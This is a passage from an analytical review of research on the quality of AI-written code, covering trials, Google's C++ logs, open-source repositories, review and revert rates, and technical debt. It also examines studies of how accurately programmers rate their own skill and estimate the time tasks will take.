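| Advanced in Java, compared with a beginner | 28% less (58% less to 13% more) | 0.16 higher (0.07 to 0.26) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which show how uncertain the estimates are. The first developer's skill may have mattered more than AI, but the ranges overlap too much to be sure. The estimated effect of AI on CodeHealth was close to zero when the first developer had little experience with AI tools. These estimates don't show whether AI helped Java beginners more than advanced developers.

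A project's CodeHealth score can also be high when AI use has added a lot of code that somebody then has to maintain. One developer used AI to add 10,788 lines to a website of about 2,500, and the result had the second-highest score of the first phase. About 90% of the new lines were comments, tests and a large styling library. The score is an average over the whole project, so adding a lot of tidy code raises it.

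### Juniors, seniors and the missing trials of agents

Trials that separate developers by experience have had mixed results on who gains most from AI, and many of them measure output instead of quality. Borg and colleagues summarise several of these trials. In a trial with about 100 participants at ANZ Bank, Copilot users wrote code with fewer bugs, and those less proficient in Python gained the most speed. Three trials at large companies, with 4,867 developers in all, found that Copilot users completed 26% more tasks, with larger gains for juniors, but didn't measure code quality directly. In a Google trial with 96 developers, senior developers were faster with AI than juniors were.

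In Jost and colleagues' study, paid Gemini seemed to improve code security more for developers with no security experience. They scored 1.80 without AI and 2.68 with paid Gemini, while developers with security experience scored 1.81 and 2.00. Each group had only 19 to 31 people, so the pattern could be due to chance. Across the whole study, developers with more general programming experience tended to write more secure code, and Jost and colleagues concluded that Gemini couldn't fully replace that experience.

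No published trial appears to have randomly assigned developers to work with or without a 2026 agent and then graded the code. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (August 2026) still described the findings on AI and code quality as unsettled and the evidence on autonomous agents as more limited. METR's 2025 trial with experienced developers used newer tools than most of these experiments, but it measured how fast they worked.

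A trial that Anthropic published in 2026 measured what developers learned. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that among 52 mostly junior engineers, those with AI scored 17% lower on a comprehension test. AI users who had it write the code scored below 40%, while those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more. The engineers chose how to use the AI, so the difference between these two groups may be due to weaker engineers delegating more. Still, a developer who understands less of a program will probably find it harder to maintain, however good the code is.

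### How much of the result is the model's?

All of these trials measure a person working with a model, and the pair can do better than either alone. Suppose developers write secure code 60% of the time and a model does so 40% of the time. If the developers use the model's code but fix half of its insecure answers, 70% of the final code is secure. AI assistance would improve security in that trial, even though the model alone writes secure code less often than the developers do. If the developers accepted all of the model's code unchanged, only 40% would be secure.

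GitHub's result therefore shows that Copilot's suggestions did more good than harm when experienced developers used them for a standard web task, but not that the suggestions were better than the developers' own code. In the Stanford trial, 87% of the secure answers from participants with AI differed substantially from anything the assistant had written, so the participants deserve much of the credit for those answers.

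GPT-4o could also write safer code than Mousavi and colleagues' 44 developers got from it. Only two of them deliberately raised security with Copilot. The researchers later reopened 38 of the saved conversations and added a request to review the code and improve its security. Copilot then fixed 13 of the 14 cases where a program might use an outdated encryption protocol. It fixed 42% of the cases where a program didn't check that it was connected to the right server, but it missed several weaknesses in the Gmail programs. Naiakshina's password experiments similarly found that human programmers could write safer code than they did when nobody asked for it.

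To judge a model's code alone, researchers have to study code written without a developer's help. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) describes experiments in which an agent makes a further change to two versions of the same program, one extended by a human and the other by an agent. The study covers four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one case, both versions passed their original tests, but the next change worked only on the human version. Measures such as length and complexity generally didn't explain the differences between human and agent code, which often came from subtler differences in how the code behaved. CodeHealth, which also scores code by its structure, might have missed such differences in Borg's experiment, but the time the second developers took could have reflected them.

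## AI-written code in working codebases

Like the trials, studies of working codebases mostly measure what developers and AI tools produce together, but they can also track the code for months to see whether anyone reverts it, fixes it or pays more to run it. The main difficulty is that developers mix AI-written code with their own, and most projects don't record which is which.

### Working out who wrote a line

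Google's tools record where each character of code came from as it enters a file. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of 3.52 million code changes that the company's developers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. If AI supplied 30 of a line's 40 characters, the line counts as 75% AI-written, and a warning about that line counts as three quarters of an AI warning and one quarter of a human one.

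The 3.52 million changes cover all of Google's programming languages, but the quality comparison covers only C++, with 10.46 million lines and about 350,000 changes. AI's share of new code in the major languages rose from 29% to 69% over the year.

Even in this log, a developer who reads an AI's answer and types out something similar counts as the author. The log also puts one-line completions and whole features written by agents in the same category, and the researchers couldn't tell which model wrote what. Weak tools from early 2025 may explain much of what they found.

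Researchers outside such companies have to look for traces of AI use. For *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment described. For comparison, they took code of similar length from the same projects, written before the first such comment. They checked 100 of the AI functions by hand, and in 87 cases the comment did describe the function as AI-generated.

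Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined the records attached to commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project. In 6,299 projects, they found 302,579 commits that were made from an AI tool's account or credited the tool as a co-author.

Both methods miss AI code that left no trace. Few developers credit ChatGPT in a comment, and those who do may be unusually careful or unusually wary of the code. Commit records probably over-represent agents, because a developer who accepts a suggestion in an editor often leaves no record of it in the project's history. A commit that credits an AI may also contain a lot of human work.

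Hidden AI use also affects the results for code labelled "human". Suppose AI-written code has 10 bugs per 1,000 lines and human-written code has 5. If a third of the code labelled "human" actually came from AI, that code will have about 6.7 bugs per 1,000 lines, and AI will look 1.5 times as buggy instead of twice as buggy. Random mislabelling like this makes real differences look smaller. Selective labelling can bias the result in either direction. For example, if developers credit AI only for code they don't trust, AI will look worse than it is.

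Company records of AI use aren't complete either. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The tools' usage logs showed no AI use by 113 of the developers in the main analysis, but 36 of them had submitted pull requests with the company's "created by AI" label.

### Fewer warnings about bugs, more about waste

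Tran and colleagues ran static analysis on the C++ code that developers submitted and compared warnings per 1,000 lines. A ratio below 1 means the AI-written code had fewer.

| Kind of warning | AI rate divided by human rate |
|---|---|
| Efficiency and use of resources | 1.23 |
| Maintainability and readability | 1.08 |
| Outdated features | 1.04 |
| Correctness and safety | 0.94 |
| Company policy and portability | 0.92 |

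The AI-written code had slightly fewer warnings about correctness and safety, which matter most to users, than the human-written code. Among these, it had 0.71 times the human rate of warnings about how long a program may safely use a piece of memory, a well-known source of bugs in C++. However, it had 1.25 times the human rate of warnings about faulty handling of numbers.

The maintainability figure is less worrying than it looks because the excess warnings are mostly about bookkeeping faults. The whole excess comes from one category, "interface and coupling", where about 99% of the warnings came from checks on how files include each other's code, such as whether a file lists everything it uses. The AI-written code did better on matters that a human reader would notice more, with 0.86 times the human rate of warnings about unclear code and 0.80 times the rate for poor names and documentation.

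Mao and colleagues found something similar in open-source projects. The analyser CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.520 for human code. AI code had more high-risk alerts than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python. The differences were tiny across dozens of measures of structure, such as length and branching. AI files contained more comments, partly because the researchers found those files by searching for comments.

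AI does better in these results than in matched samples outside projects, where models working alone usually wrote less secure Python and Java than humans did. This is probably partly because developers review and rework AI's suggestions before committing them, as Mao and colleagues suggest. Developers also choose when to use AI, presumably more often for work it does well.

Google's engineers aren't typical developers, since they passed a selective hiring process and work under strict review. But the same engineers supervised the AI-written code, so the study compares code they wrote by hand with code they produced using AI. AI had little effect on the rate of warnings about bugs. In a company with weaker review, developers might catch fewer of AI's mistakes, but the code they write by hand would probably be worse too.

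### Extra loops and needless copies

Most of the extra efficiency warnings at Google were about needless copying of data, which was 1.39 times as common in AI-written code. Suppose a program has to add a batch of messages to an archive, and nothing needs the batch afterwards. Either of these C++ functions will do it:

```cpp
// With a loop and copies
void Archive(std::vector<std::string> batch,
             std::vector<std::string>& archive) {
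  for (size_t i = 0; i < batch.size(); i++) {
    std::string message = batch[i];  // first copy
    archive.push_back(message);      // second copy
  }
}

// With the standard library
void Archive(std::vector<std::string> batch,
             std::vector<std::string>& archive) {
  std::move(batch.begin(), batch.end(),
            std::back_inserter(archive));
}
```

The first version copies the text of each message twice, so a message of a million characters requires copying two million. The second gives the archive the memory that already holds the text, and copies only a few dozen bytes that record where the text is.

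AI-written C++ at Google used about twice as many loops as human-written C++, and it used the standard library less. How much less is unclear, because the ratio in the paper's table is about 0.4, which would mean 60% less, but a figure of 30% to 40% less is given in the text. Tran and colleagues think that general-purpose models write their own loops because they don't know a company's internal libraries. A newly hired programmer wouldn't know those libraries at first either.

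The researchers also tracked the processing and memory used by functions written mostly by AI and by functions written mostly by humans. Over the year, processing use grew to about 1.31 times its starting level for the AI functions and about 1.25 times for the human functions. Memory use grew to 1.36 times its starting level for the AI functions and 1.25 times for the human functions. The paper's headline figure of a 5% to 8% increase comes from these numbers.

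But that figure compares growth in resource use across different functions. It doesn't show that an AI's version of a function uses 5% more resources than a human's version would. The AI functions may have gained more features, or other parts of the program may have started to call them more often. Tran and colleagues grouped functions by how much developers had edited them, and measured each function's resource use as a share of its application's total. This removes the effect of an application getting busier overall, but not of one function getting busier within it. Extra copying probably explains some of the gap, though the study can't show how much.

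A small experiment in the same paper tests efficiency more directly. The researchers took 50 C++ functions that each had at least one efficiency warning, removed the code inside, and had an agent write it again. Each new version scored 1 if it was more efficient than the original, 0.5 if about the same and 0 if less efficient. The average was 0.294 with a basic prompt and 0.385 when the prompt described the specific kinds of waste to avoid.

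Tran and colleagues correctly present this as a 31% improvement, but any average below 0.5 means that the new versions were worse than the originals more often than they were better. That is a poor result for the agent, especially as the researchers had chosen originals with known inefficiencies. The better prompt also reduced efficiency warnings only from 1.26 to 1.12 per function. So a reminder helps, but in this test the agent's code was still less efficient than the code it replaced.

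### Bigger changes get more comments

Reviewers at Google left 1.39 times as many comments on AI-written changes as on human-written ones. They also opened 1.92 times as many blocking threads, discussions the author must resolve before submitting the change. A reader could conclude from the second figure alone that reviewers found AI's code much worse.

The figures are unadjusted, though, and AI-written changes were much larger. The median AI change was 89 lines and touched three files, compared with 33 lines and two files for the median human change. If reviewers opened blocking threads at the same rate per line regardless of who wrote the code, AI changes would get about 2.7 times as many as human changes. The actual ratio was 1.92, which means AI changes got about 30% fewer blocking threads per line.

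That calculation is rough because it relies on medians and because reviewers don't comment in proportion to length. They may skim a long change and read a short one closely. AI changes also contained a larger share of new code, which may raise different questions than edits to old code. The 1.92 figure shows that each AI-written change made more work for reviewers, but it isn't good evidence that the code was worse.

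He and colleagues made a fairer comparison at the company with the output target by comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusting for the number of lines and files. After the company set its target, pull requests with the AI label got about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. They didn't go through more rounds of review, which would be expected if reviewers kept sending them back for corrections. Google's gap might shrink by a similar amount with the same adjustments, but Tran and colleagues don't report adjusted figures for review.

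Size may also explain a widely quoted claim that AI code has 1.7 times as many problems. The figure comes from CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), which found an average of 10.83 issues in AI-co-authored pull requests and 6.45 in human ones. Longer AI changes would produce a gap in issues per pull request even if every line were equally good. If the AI changes in CodeRabbit's sample were 2.7 times as long as the human ones, like those at Google, they would have had fewer issues per line.

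CodeRabbit sells an AI tool for reviewing code, so it benefits if people believe AI-written code needs more review. Its sample was small, with 320 AI-co-authored pull requests and 150 that the company assumed were human because they showed no sign of AI. Knowles (2025) reports in *Study finds AI-generated code far buggier than human work* that CodeRabbit used a Poisson model to calculate its margins of error. The simplest version of that model assumes that issues are spread fairly evenly, but CodeRabbit says some AI pull requests had far more issues than the rest. The true margins are therefore probably wider.

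### Reverts and later fixes

In Google's data, AI-written code had fewer correctness warnings per line, but about 1.3 times as many build failures per change, where the automated system can't assemble the program or its checks fail. It also had about 1.3 times as many findings per change from sanitizers, tools that check a running program for errors such as misuse of memory. A change that is 2.7 times as long has more places for errors, so AI-written code could have more failures per change and still be no worse per line.

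Developers reverted AI-written changes at about 0.9 times the rate for human-written ones, even though the AI-written changes were longer. This is some of the best evidence in favour of AI's code, because a revert usually means somebody judged the change to be a mistake. But teams often repair a fault instead of withdrawing the whole change, and the revert rate doesn't measure how slow or awkward code is. New code also made up a median of 83% of an AI-written change, compared with 60% of a human-written one, and new code may be less likely to break something people already depend on.

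If AI-written code had more hidden bugs, developers should have to fix it more often later. Researchers looked for this at one company, where the chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44 a month, up from 21 before the target. The researchers' main estimate is that developers' own use of AI accounts for roughly a 1.5-fold increase.

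Reviewers couldn't keep up, so the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. If AI's code had been much worse than what developers wrote before, this drop in human review should have let many faults through.

To check, He and colleagues looked at what developers did in the week after merging a pull request. Those who had merged one with the AI label were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than those who had merged one without it. Faulty code may not explain this gap, because the researchers found a similar one in a placebo test, which repeats an analysis on an outcome that the suspected cause shouldn't affect. They counted pull requests for new features, which a developer wouldn't open because of a bug in earlier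 code. Developers who had merged a pull request with the AI label were 4.8 points more likely to open these too.

So developers who used AI were mostly just busier afterwards. The formal test put the difference between the two increases at 0.3 points (p = 0.78), and the result over two weeks was similar. These numbers imply a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so the result is evidence against a large increase in bugs but not a small one. The test also left out fixes by anyone other than the original author, and it counted fixes whether or not they touched the same code. Nearly half of all pull requests were followed within a week by a bug fix from the same author, so most of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the earlier change.

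The company's revert figures are weaker evidence than Google's because they measure the share of all pull requests that were reverts, which fell slightly, rather than how often AI's code was reverted. Pull requests with the AI label were also less likely to be reverts themselves, but that may be because developers hardly need AI to undo a change.

Mao and colleagues did find that AI code needed more later work. In the first week after a commit, it received about as many further edits as human code, but by 30 and 90 days it had received more, from more people. Commits that fixed something were also slightly more common. However, the comparison is flawed because the researchers, to avoid immature code, took their human examples only from periods when a project's size was fairly stable, but set no such condition for the AI code. Code from stable periods tends to get fewer edits, whoever wrote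 it.

### Does the debt build up?

Liu and colleagues tried to measure technical debt by running static analysis on files just before and just after each AI-authored commit, then checking whether each new issue was still in the latest version of the project.

The AI-written commits introduced 484,366 new issues. About 89% were code smells, which are signs of poor maintainability such as unused variables or code that catches every error without specifying which kind. Only 9% of the commits introduced any issues, but those commits averaged 17.5 each. Some faults were serious. In one project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. A maintainer fixed it three weeks later. In another project, the agent Devin used an undefined variable, and the error was not fixed for 42 days.

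AI commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced, but they introduced more correctness and security issues than they fixed. The method favours AI a little in this comparison. It counted a new issue only if it was on a line that the commit changed, but it counted an old issue as fixed whenever the issue disappeared from the file, including when the commit deleted the surrounding code.

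Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues they could track were still there in the latest version. They conclude that AI code can bring long-term maintenance costs. That is surely true, but human code can bring them too, and the study didn't compare the two because the researchers couldn't be sure that any recent code was free of AI. They also cite earlier research in which human programmers' code smells stayed in projects for a long time.

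GitClear, which sells software that analyses developers' work, has published the best-known figures on copied code. It found that duplicated blocks rose by 81% between 2023 and 2026, while refactoring, the tidying of existing code, fell by 70% (reported in Mackay, 2026, *AI is writing more code than ever, but is it good enough?*).

GitClear's figures are trends across all code and don't compare AI code with human code. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that a quarter of the commits in GitClear's data were AI-assisted. If human habits hadn't changed and all commits were the same size, AI-assisted commits would need over four times as much duplication as human ones to produce an 81% rise. But in Mao and colleagues' matched samples, about 14% of lines in AI code were duplicates, compared with 28% in human code. The two measures differ, and AI could still have encouraged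 people to copy more, but GitClear's trend doesn't show that AI's own code is more repetitive.

GitClear's figure of an 81% rise over three years is also hard to reconcile with its earlier figures, unless it changed its measure or duplication later fell sharply. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) reported fourfold growth in copied code, and LeadDev quoted an eightfold rise in one kind of duplicated block during 2024 alone.

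A study announced in September 2026 should provide the human comparison that Liu and colleagues lacked. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) have published their plan, *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, but no results yet, so the title is a prediction. They will take issues that developers of established open-source projects resolved before 2021, when AI could hardly have written the fixes. They will restore each project to its state before the fix, have AI agents resolve the same issue, and run the same analysers on both versions. Because they will generate the AI code themselves, they won't have to guess which code AI wrote.

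They plan to estimate how debt grows across releases by adding up the differences between the human and AI fixes over each project's history. They acknowledge that this assumes fixes don't affect one another. In a real project, an awkward fix can make the next one harder, and a developer who notices the mess may clean it up. As with SWE-bench Verified, the models may have seen the human fixes in training, and the people who wrote those fixes probably knew their projects well.

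## How programmers rate themselves, and how they score on tests

The best-known evidence on whether programmers overrate themselves comes from surveys of tens of thousands of developers, but the surveys didn't test respondents' skill. Other researchers have tested much smaller groups of programmers and compared their scores with how they rated themselves.

### Almost 70% above average

In 2019, Stack Overflow asked its users to rate their own competence, given the kind of work they did and their years of experience. *Of course you are an above average developer right*, a blog post about the survey, lists the five answers, which ran from "far below average" to "far above average". Of the 71,779 people who answered, 45.1% chose "a little above average" and roughly another quarter chose "far above average", so almost 70% rated themselves above average. Fewer than 10% rated themselves below average.

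Most of the developers Stack Overflow surveyed rated themselves above average, which Stack Overflow called statistically unlikely, "to put it mildly". This is an example of the better-than-average effect, the finding that on many skills more people rate themselves above average than below it. Some of them may have been right, because developers can mean different things by competence.

The respondents also weren't a random sample of developers. Women made up 11% of those in the United States, compared with about 20% of the country's software developers, and men were much more likely to rate themselves above average. This imbalance can't have mattered much, because even if the gap between men and women were 20 percentage points, raising women's share to 20% would lower the American figure by less than two points. Keen programmers may have been more likely to fill in the survey, which could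 be a more serious problem. About 80% of the respondents said they code as a hobby, so they may have been better than the developers who ignored the survey.

Many engineers overrate themselves even when they compare themselves with colleagues at their own company. In SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, the psychologist David Dunning describes a study of engineers at two software companies in the San Francisco Bay Area. At one company, 32% of the engineers said they were in the top 5% for skill and quality of work, compared with 42% at the other. Dunning doesn't name the study, but the figures match those from Todd Zenger's 1992 research.

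Only 5% of engineers can be in the top 5% on any one measure, so at least 27% of the engineers at the first company and 37% at the second were wrong, unless they were judging by different measures. This is stronger evidence of overplacement than the Stack Overflow survey, but it comes from two companies more than 30 years ago. Engineers there may also have had a reason to exaggerate, for example if they thought their answers could affect their pay.

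### Beginners and other doubters

Many programmers underrate themselves, or believe they do. In the 2019 survey, new developers were much less likely than others to call themselves above average, and the share who did so rose with experience until about ten years. Stack Overflow took this as evidence of impostor syndrome, in which people doubt their ability and fear being exposed as frauds.

The pattern is odd because respondents were supposed to allow for their experience. If they had compared themselves only with developers at the same stage, such as first-years with other first-years, the share rating themselves above average would be about the same at every stage. Beginners may have found this hard, since most of the programmers they work with and learn from know more than they do. Veterans surrounded by juniors could make the opposite mistake. Without a test of skill, the survey can't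 show whether beginners underrate themselves, veterans overrate themselves, or both.

Men's confidence also grew much faster with experience than that of women and non-binary developers. Silveira, Musse and colleagues, in *Confidence in Programming Skills*, analyze the site's 2018 survey of 101,592 developers from 183 countries. They report that 29.73% of women, 24.5% of non-binary respondents and 17.28% of men agreed that they weren't as good as their peers. Most people of every gender disagreed or took no side. Dice's *Imposter Syndrome Decreases as Tech Pros Gain Experience* (2018) uses the same survey and reports that self-doubt fades over a career.

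Hicks, however, reported in an article for the programming site freeCodeCamp that impostor syndrome affected men as much as women. He looked at how engineers felt after real job interviews arranged through an online platform. Both results can be true, because someone can doubt how one interview went without thinking they are worse than their peers in general.

A confidence gap between men and women doesn't show which group is mistaken. Dunning told SmartPlanet that when men and women do equally well on a mathematics quiz, the men think they did fine while the women greatly underestimate their results. If the same is true of programming, part of the gap comes from women underrating themselves, and it could shrink without men lowering their self-ratings. In any case, a sizeable minority of programmers don't overrate their skill.

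### A skill test for 104 professionals

*Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill*, by Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl, provides some of the best evidence on working programmers. The researchers paid two software companies, one in Poland and one in Ukraine, to let 104 Java developers take part in the study during working hours. The developers averaged 7.5 years of professional experience, and their employers classed 27% as junior, 43% as intermediate and 30% as senior.

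The developers first rated their own skill from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). They then read descriptions of nine programming tasks and estimated how long each would take. Four were small projects that would take days or weeks, which the developers didn't have to build. The other five were short exercises, mostly changes to existing code, which they then did in a normal programming environment.

The researchers used the Rasch model to turn the results into a skill score. The model puts people's skill and the difficulty of tasks on the same scale. In the model's simplest form, a person with skill *s* has a chance of 1 / (1 + e^(*d*−*s*)) of solving a task of difficulty *d*. If skill and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. Developers who do the same tasks and solve the same number get the same score, whichever ones they solved. Because the model accounts for difficulty, it can also be used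 to compare people who did different sets of tasks.

The median developer scored −0.12, where 0 is the average difficulty of the tasks. A quarter of the developers scored below −0.88 and another quarter above 0.62. According to the formula, a developer at the 25th percentile would solve a task of average difficulty 29% of the time, the median developer 47% and one at the 75th percentile 65%. Two of the 104 developers made no noticeable progress on any task.

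| Task | All developers who solved it | Lowest-skilled quarter | Highest-skilled quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a feature to a coffee machine's program | 96% | 83% | 100% |
| Write tests for a program that lists files | 74% | 43% | 95% |
| Add a feature to a cash machine's program | 66% | 42% | 83% |
| Change a program that controls a laser | 43% | 11% | 59% |
| Fix and extend a program for ordering laboratory tests | 15% | 7% | 24% |

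For each row, the researchers grouped developers by their results on the other four tasks, so the highest-skilled quarter's lead doesn't come from counting that row's task in the measure of skill.

The task in the last row wasn't huge, since the few who solved it needed a median of 39 minutes, but 85% of these professionals failed it. A model that also failed it would be doing no worse than most of them.

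### How well self-ratings predicted the scores

Jørgensen and colleagues checked how well the developers' opinions of themselves, and several things that an employer might look at, matched the test scores.

| Indicator | Correlation with measured skill | How often it picked the better of two developers |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's grade (junior, intermediate or senior) | 0.14 | 57% |
| Years as a professional developer | 0.28 | 60% |
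| Years of programming in Java | 0.31 | 62% |
| Self-rated programming skill | 0.29 | 65% |
| Self-rated skill in Java | 0.27 | 64% |
| Confidence in knowing how to solve the nine tasks | 0.37 | 64% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the self-ratings put the developers in exactly the same order as the test did, and 0 would mean no relationship. The last column may be easier to interpret. When one developer rated themselves 4 and another 3, the one with the lower self-rating had the higher test score about 35% of the time, compared with 50% if the order were guessed by tossing a coin. The calculation leaves out pairs who gave themselves the same rating, which must be common on a five-point scale. For those pairs, the ratings don't show who scored higher.

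Developers' opinions of themselves were still a better guide to their skill than their employers' grades. 26% of the senior developers scored in the lowest quarter of the whole group, about what you'd expect if the companies had assigned the title at random. Clients paid about 44% more for a senior developer than for a junior. The companies may have based their grades on other things, such as whether someone could work without support. Their standards also differed, and the median junior at one company scored higher than the median intermediate developer at the other. But even within a single company, the correlation between grade and skill was only 0.19 at one and 0.12 at the other.

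Dunning told SmartPlanet that supervisors and peers usually judge a person's work much more accurately than the person does. That may be true of a manager who sees the work every day, but these job grades are weak evidence for it.

The correlation is weak partly because five short tasks can't measure skill perfectly. If half of the variation on each task came from lasting differences between people, as Nichols found for programming speed, a perfect test would only raise the correlation from 0.29 to about 0.32. Success and failure are probably noisier measures than speed, so the true figure may be a bit higher. The test also covered only small Java tasks. A developer who is excellent at designing large systems may rate themselves highly for it and still do badly on a small task like the laser controller.

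Jørgensen and Bergersen have a financial interest in the company that owns the test, which gives them a reason to welcome evidence that self-ratings and job titles are unreliable. However, an engineer at that company produced the scores automatically, without seeing the developers' self-ratings or estimates. The result is also typical of other fields. The researchers cite a summary of more than 2,000 studies in which people's self-ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with their actual performance, so programmers seem to judge themselves about as accurately as other people do.

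### Poor self-knowledge isn't the same as inflation

The lowest-skilled quarter of developers rated themselves 3.3 on average, the second quarter 3.3, the third 3.5 and the highest 4.0. The weakest developers rated themselves nearly as highly as those in the middle of the group. This looks like the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that the lowest scorers overrate themselves most, though psychologists disagree about its cause.

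These ratings don't show whether the developers as a group thought too highly of themselves. If all 104 had rated themselves one point lower, the averages would sound modest, at 2.3 to 3.0, but the correlation and the share of correct picks would be the same. A correlation measures whether people are in the right order, so it can be weak or strong whether they overrate or underrate themselves.

The five-point scale can't settle the matter either, because a 3 has no fixed meaning. One developer may think of an expert as the best person in their office, and another as someone who designs programming languages. *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (2018) tested whether developers rate themselves differently when a scale comes with more context. Its results may mean that experienced developers underrated their Java skills when the scale lacked that context. If so, developers could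 look modest on one questionnaire and confident on another without changing their opinion of their own skill.

Jørgensen and colleagues say their data support the idea that less skilled developers overestimated themselves. Their strongest evidence from the self-ratings is a graph in which self-rated Java skill falls along with test scores, then rises again among the lowest scorers. They describe this as happening in the bottom half of the scores, but the rise is only among developers who scored below −1, fewer than a quarter of the total. That group had at most 26 people, so the rise could easily be chance.

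### Too optimistic about big jobs, too pessimistic about small ones

The time estimates are more informative about the direction of the errors, because an hour means the same to everybody.

| Average estimate | Lowest-skilled quarter | Second | Third | Highest-skilled quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large tasks | 43 hours | 95 hours | 107 hours | 66 hours |
| Small tasks | 278 minutes | 143 minutes | 128 minutes | 112 minutes |

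The weakest quarter of developers gave the lowest estimates for the large tasks and by far the highest for the small ones. Their estimates for the large tasks were probably too optimistic, judging by two of the systems that other companies had already built in earlier studies. Six companies had needed between 29 and 527 hours, with a median of 215, to build the first system, a website about scientific articles. The weakest developers estimated 40. Four companies had needed between 85 and 155 hours to build the second, a database of research studies. The weakest developers estimated 61 hours and the other three quarters estimated between 129 and 225, so only the weakest were clearly too optimistic about the database. The researchers could compare the estimates for the remaining two systems only with other people's estimates.

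The link between skill and estimates on large tasks was also fairly weak (p = 0.038). The correlation wasn't significant for any single large task, partly because the best developers gave quite low estimates too. They may have done so because they really would have been quicker.

The evidence on the small tasks is much stronger. Less skilled developers tended to give higher time estimates on all five, with correlations between skill and estimated time of −0.29 to −0.50. Nearly everybody got the coffee machine task right. Jørgensen (2019) explains in *Predicting software development skill from effort predictions* that developers received four pages of description and 14 pages of code, but had to write or change only a few lines. The weakest quarter estimated nearly five hours, about 18 times the median of 16 minutes taken by those who succeeded. The best quarter estimated 98 minutes, about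 10 times the 10 minutes they took.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest one explanation for both results: low skill mainly makes people less certain about a task, and the direction of their error depends on how the task looks. Developers usually estimate by recalling similar jobs. A weak developer who sees 14 pages of code may not realise that nearly all of it can stay as it is, so they recall reworking a large program and estimate too much time. They may estimate too little for a new website, because a description of a few paragraphs can involve weeks of work. A skilled developer notices that the site will also need, for instance, a way to handle damaged files, and adds time for it.

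People who are unsure also tend to guess close to a typical value, which is too high for a small job and too low for a large one. Consistent with this, the weakest developers estimated that a large task would take about 9 times as long as a small one, while the best estimated 35 times.

This is similar to what Moore and Healy found about test scores, which people usually overestimate when a test is hard and underestimate when it is easy. It also means that a developer can be overconfident about one task and underconfident about another in the same hour. The weakest developers, for example, were overconfident when planning a website and underconfident when looking at the coffee machine.

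The lowest-skilled quarter of programmers misjudged their own ability to estimate. They rated it 3.1 out of 5, slightly higher than the two middle quarters rated theirs (2.8 and 2.9), although their estimates were probably the least accurate.

Clients who choose the lowest bid risk hiring a weak developer. One of the large tasks was to write a program that recommends running shoes. A client who picked at random from the quarter of developers with the lowest estimates for that task would have had a 55% chance of getting one of the weakest developers and an 18% chance of getting one of the best. On the task of writing tests, however, choosing the lower of two estimates picked the better developer 70% of the time, more often than the developers' own ratings did.

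### Students who knew their score but not their rank

Researchers can measure overestimation directly by asking programmers to predict a result and then checking it. Tenenberg and Murphy (2006), in *Knowing What I Know*, gave computer science students a quiz on data structures, the standard ways of organising information in a program. The students estimated their scores before and after the quiz. Their estimates correlated highly with their real scores, especially those made afterwards.

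The students were much worse at judging how they compared with their classmates. Those in the lower quarters of the class were the least accurate, and they showed the same better-than-average effect as Stack Overflow's users. This fits Moore and Healy's explanation, since the students had seen their own answers but nobody else's. It also suggests that surveys asking people whether they are above average rely on a judgment people make particularly badly. A programmer could greatly overrate their rank and still have a good idea of which parts of their code are likely to fail.

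Tenenberg and Murphy warn that their students had the advantages of already knowing the subject, answering questions with clear right answers, and expecting someone to check their estimates. A developer who finishes a feature at work often has only the first of these advantages. Students can also overestimate their scores even when the correlation is high. If every student had guessed exactly two points too high, the estimates would still have correlated perfectly with the scores.

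Students did overestimate themselves when they judged programs instead of quiz answers. In *Exploring students self confidence in their programming solutions*, Strickroth asked students how confident they were in the code they submitted and compared their answers with test results. Most were highly confident. Students often overestimated how correct their code was, and only a few underestimated it. More confident students tended to do better, but confidence did not reliably predict an individual student's result.

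The students' confidence was more often justified on tests of syntax (whether the code follows the language's rules) than on tests of whether the program worked correctly. This is what one would expect, since editors and compilers flag syntax errors immediately but don't flag a program that calculates the wrong total. Their confidence fell over the semester, and when they retook a test, both their code and their judgement of it improved.

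Professionals have made similar mistakes. Most of the freelancers in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment wrongly thought their code was secure, and some engineers thought they spent twice as much time on testing as they did. Because these are cases of overestimation, they are more relevant to Fodor's complaint about stupid mistakes than any survey about being above average, though security is an unusually hard subject.

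### Which method found the most bugs?

Programmers can also misjudge their own work without flattering themselves. Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues (2024), in *On (Mis)Perceptions of Testing Effectiveness*, taught final-year computer science students three ways to find faults in code:

- Code reading: work out piece by piece what the code does, without running it.
- Branch testing: choose tests that send the program down each possible path at every decision.
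- Equivalence partitioning: sort the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, and test an example from each group.

The students had little or no professional experience, but they got 12 hours of training and a week of practice. Each student then used all three methods, on three different programs of a little over 200 lines each. The researchers had put seven faults into each program, and it was possible to find all of them with any of the methods. Afterwards, the students said which method had helped them find the most faults.

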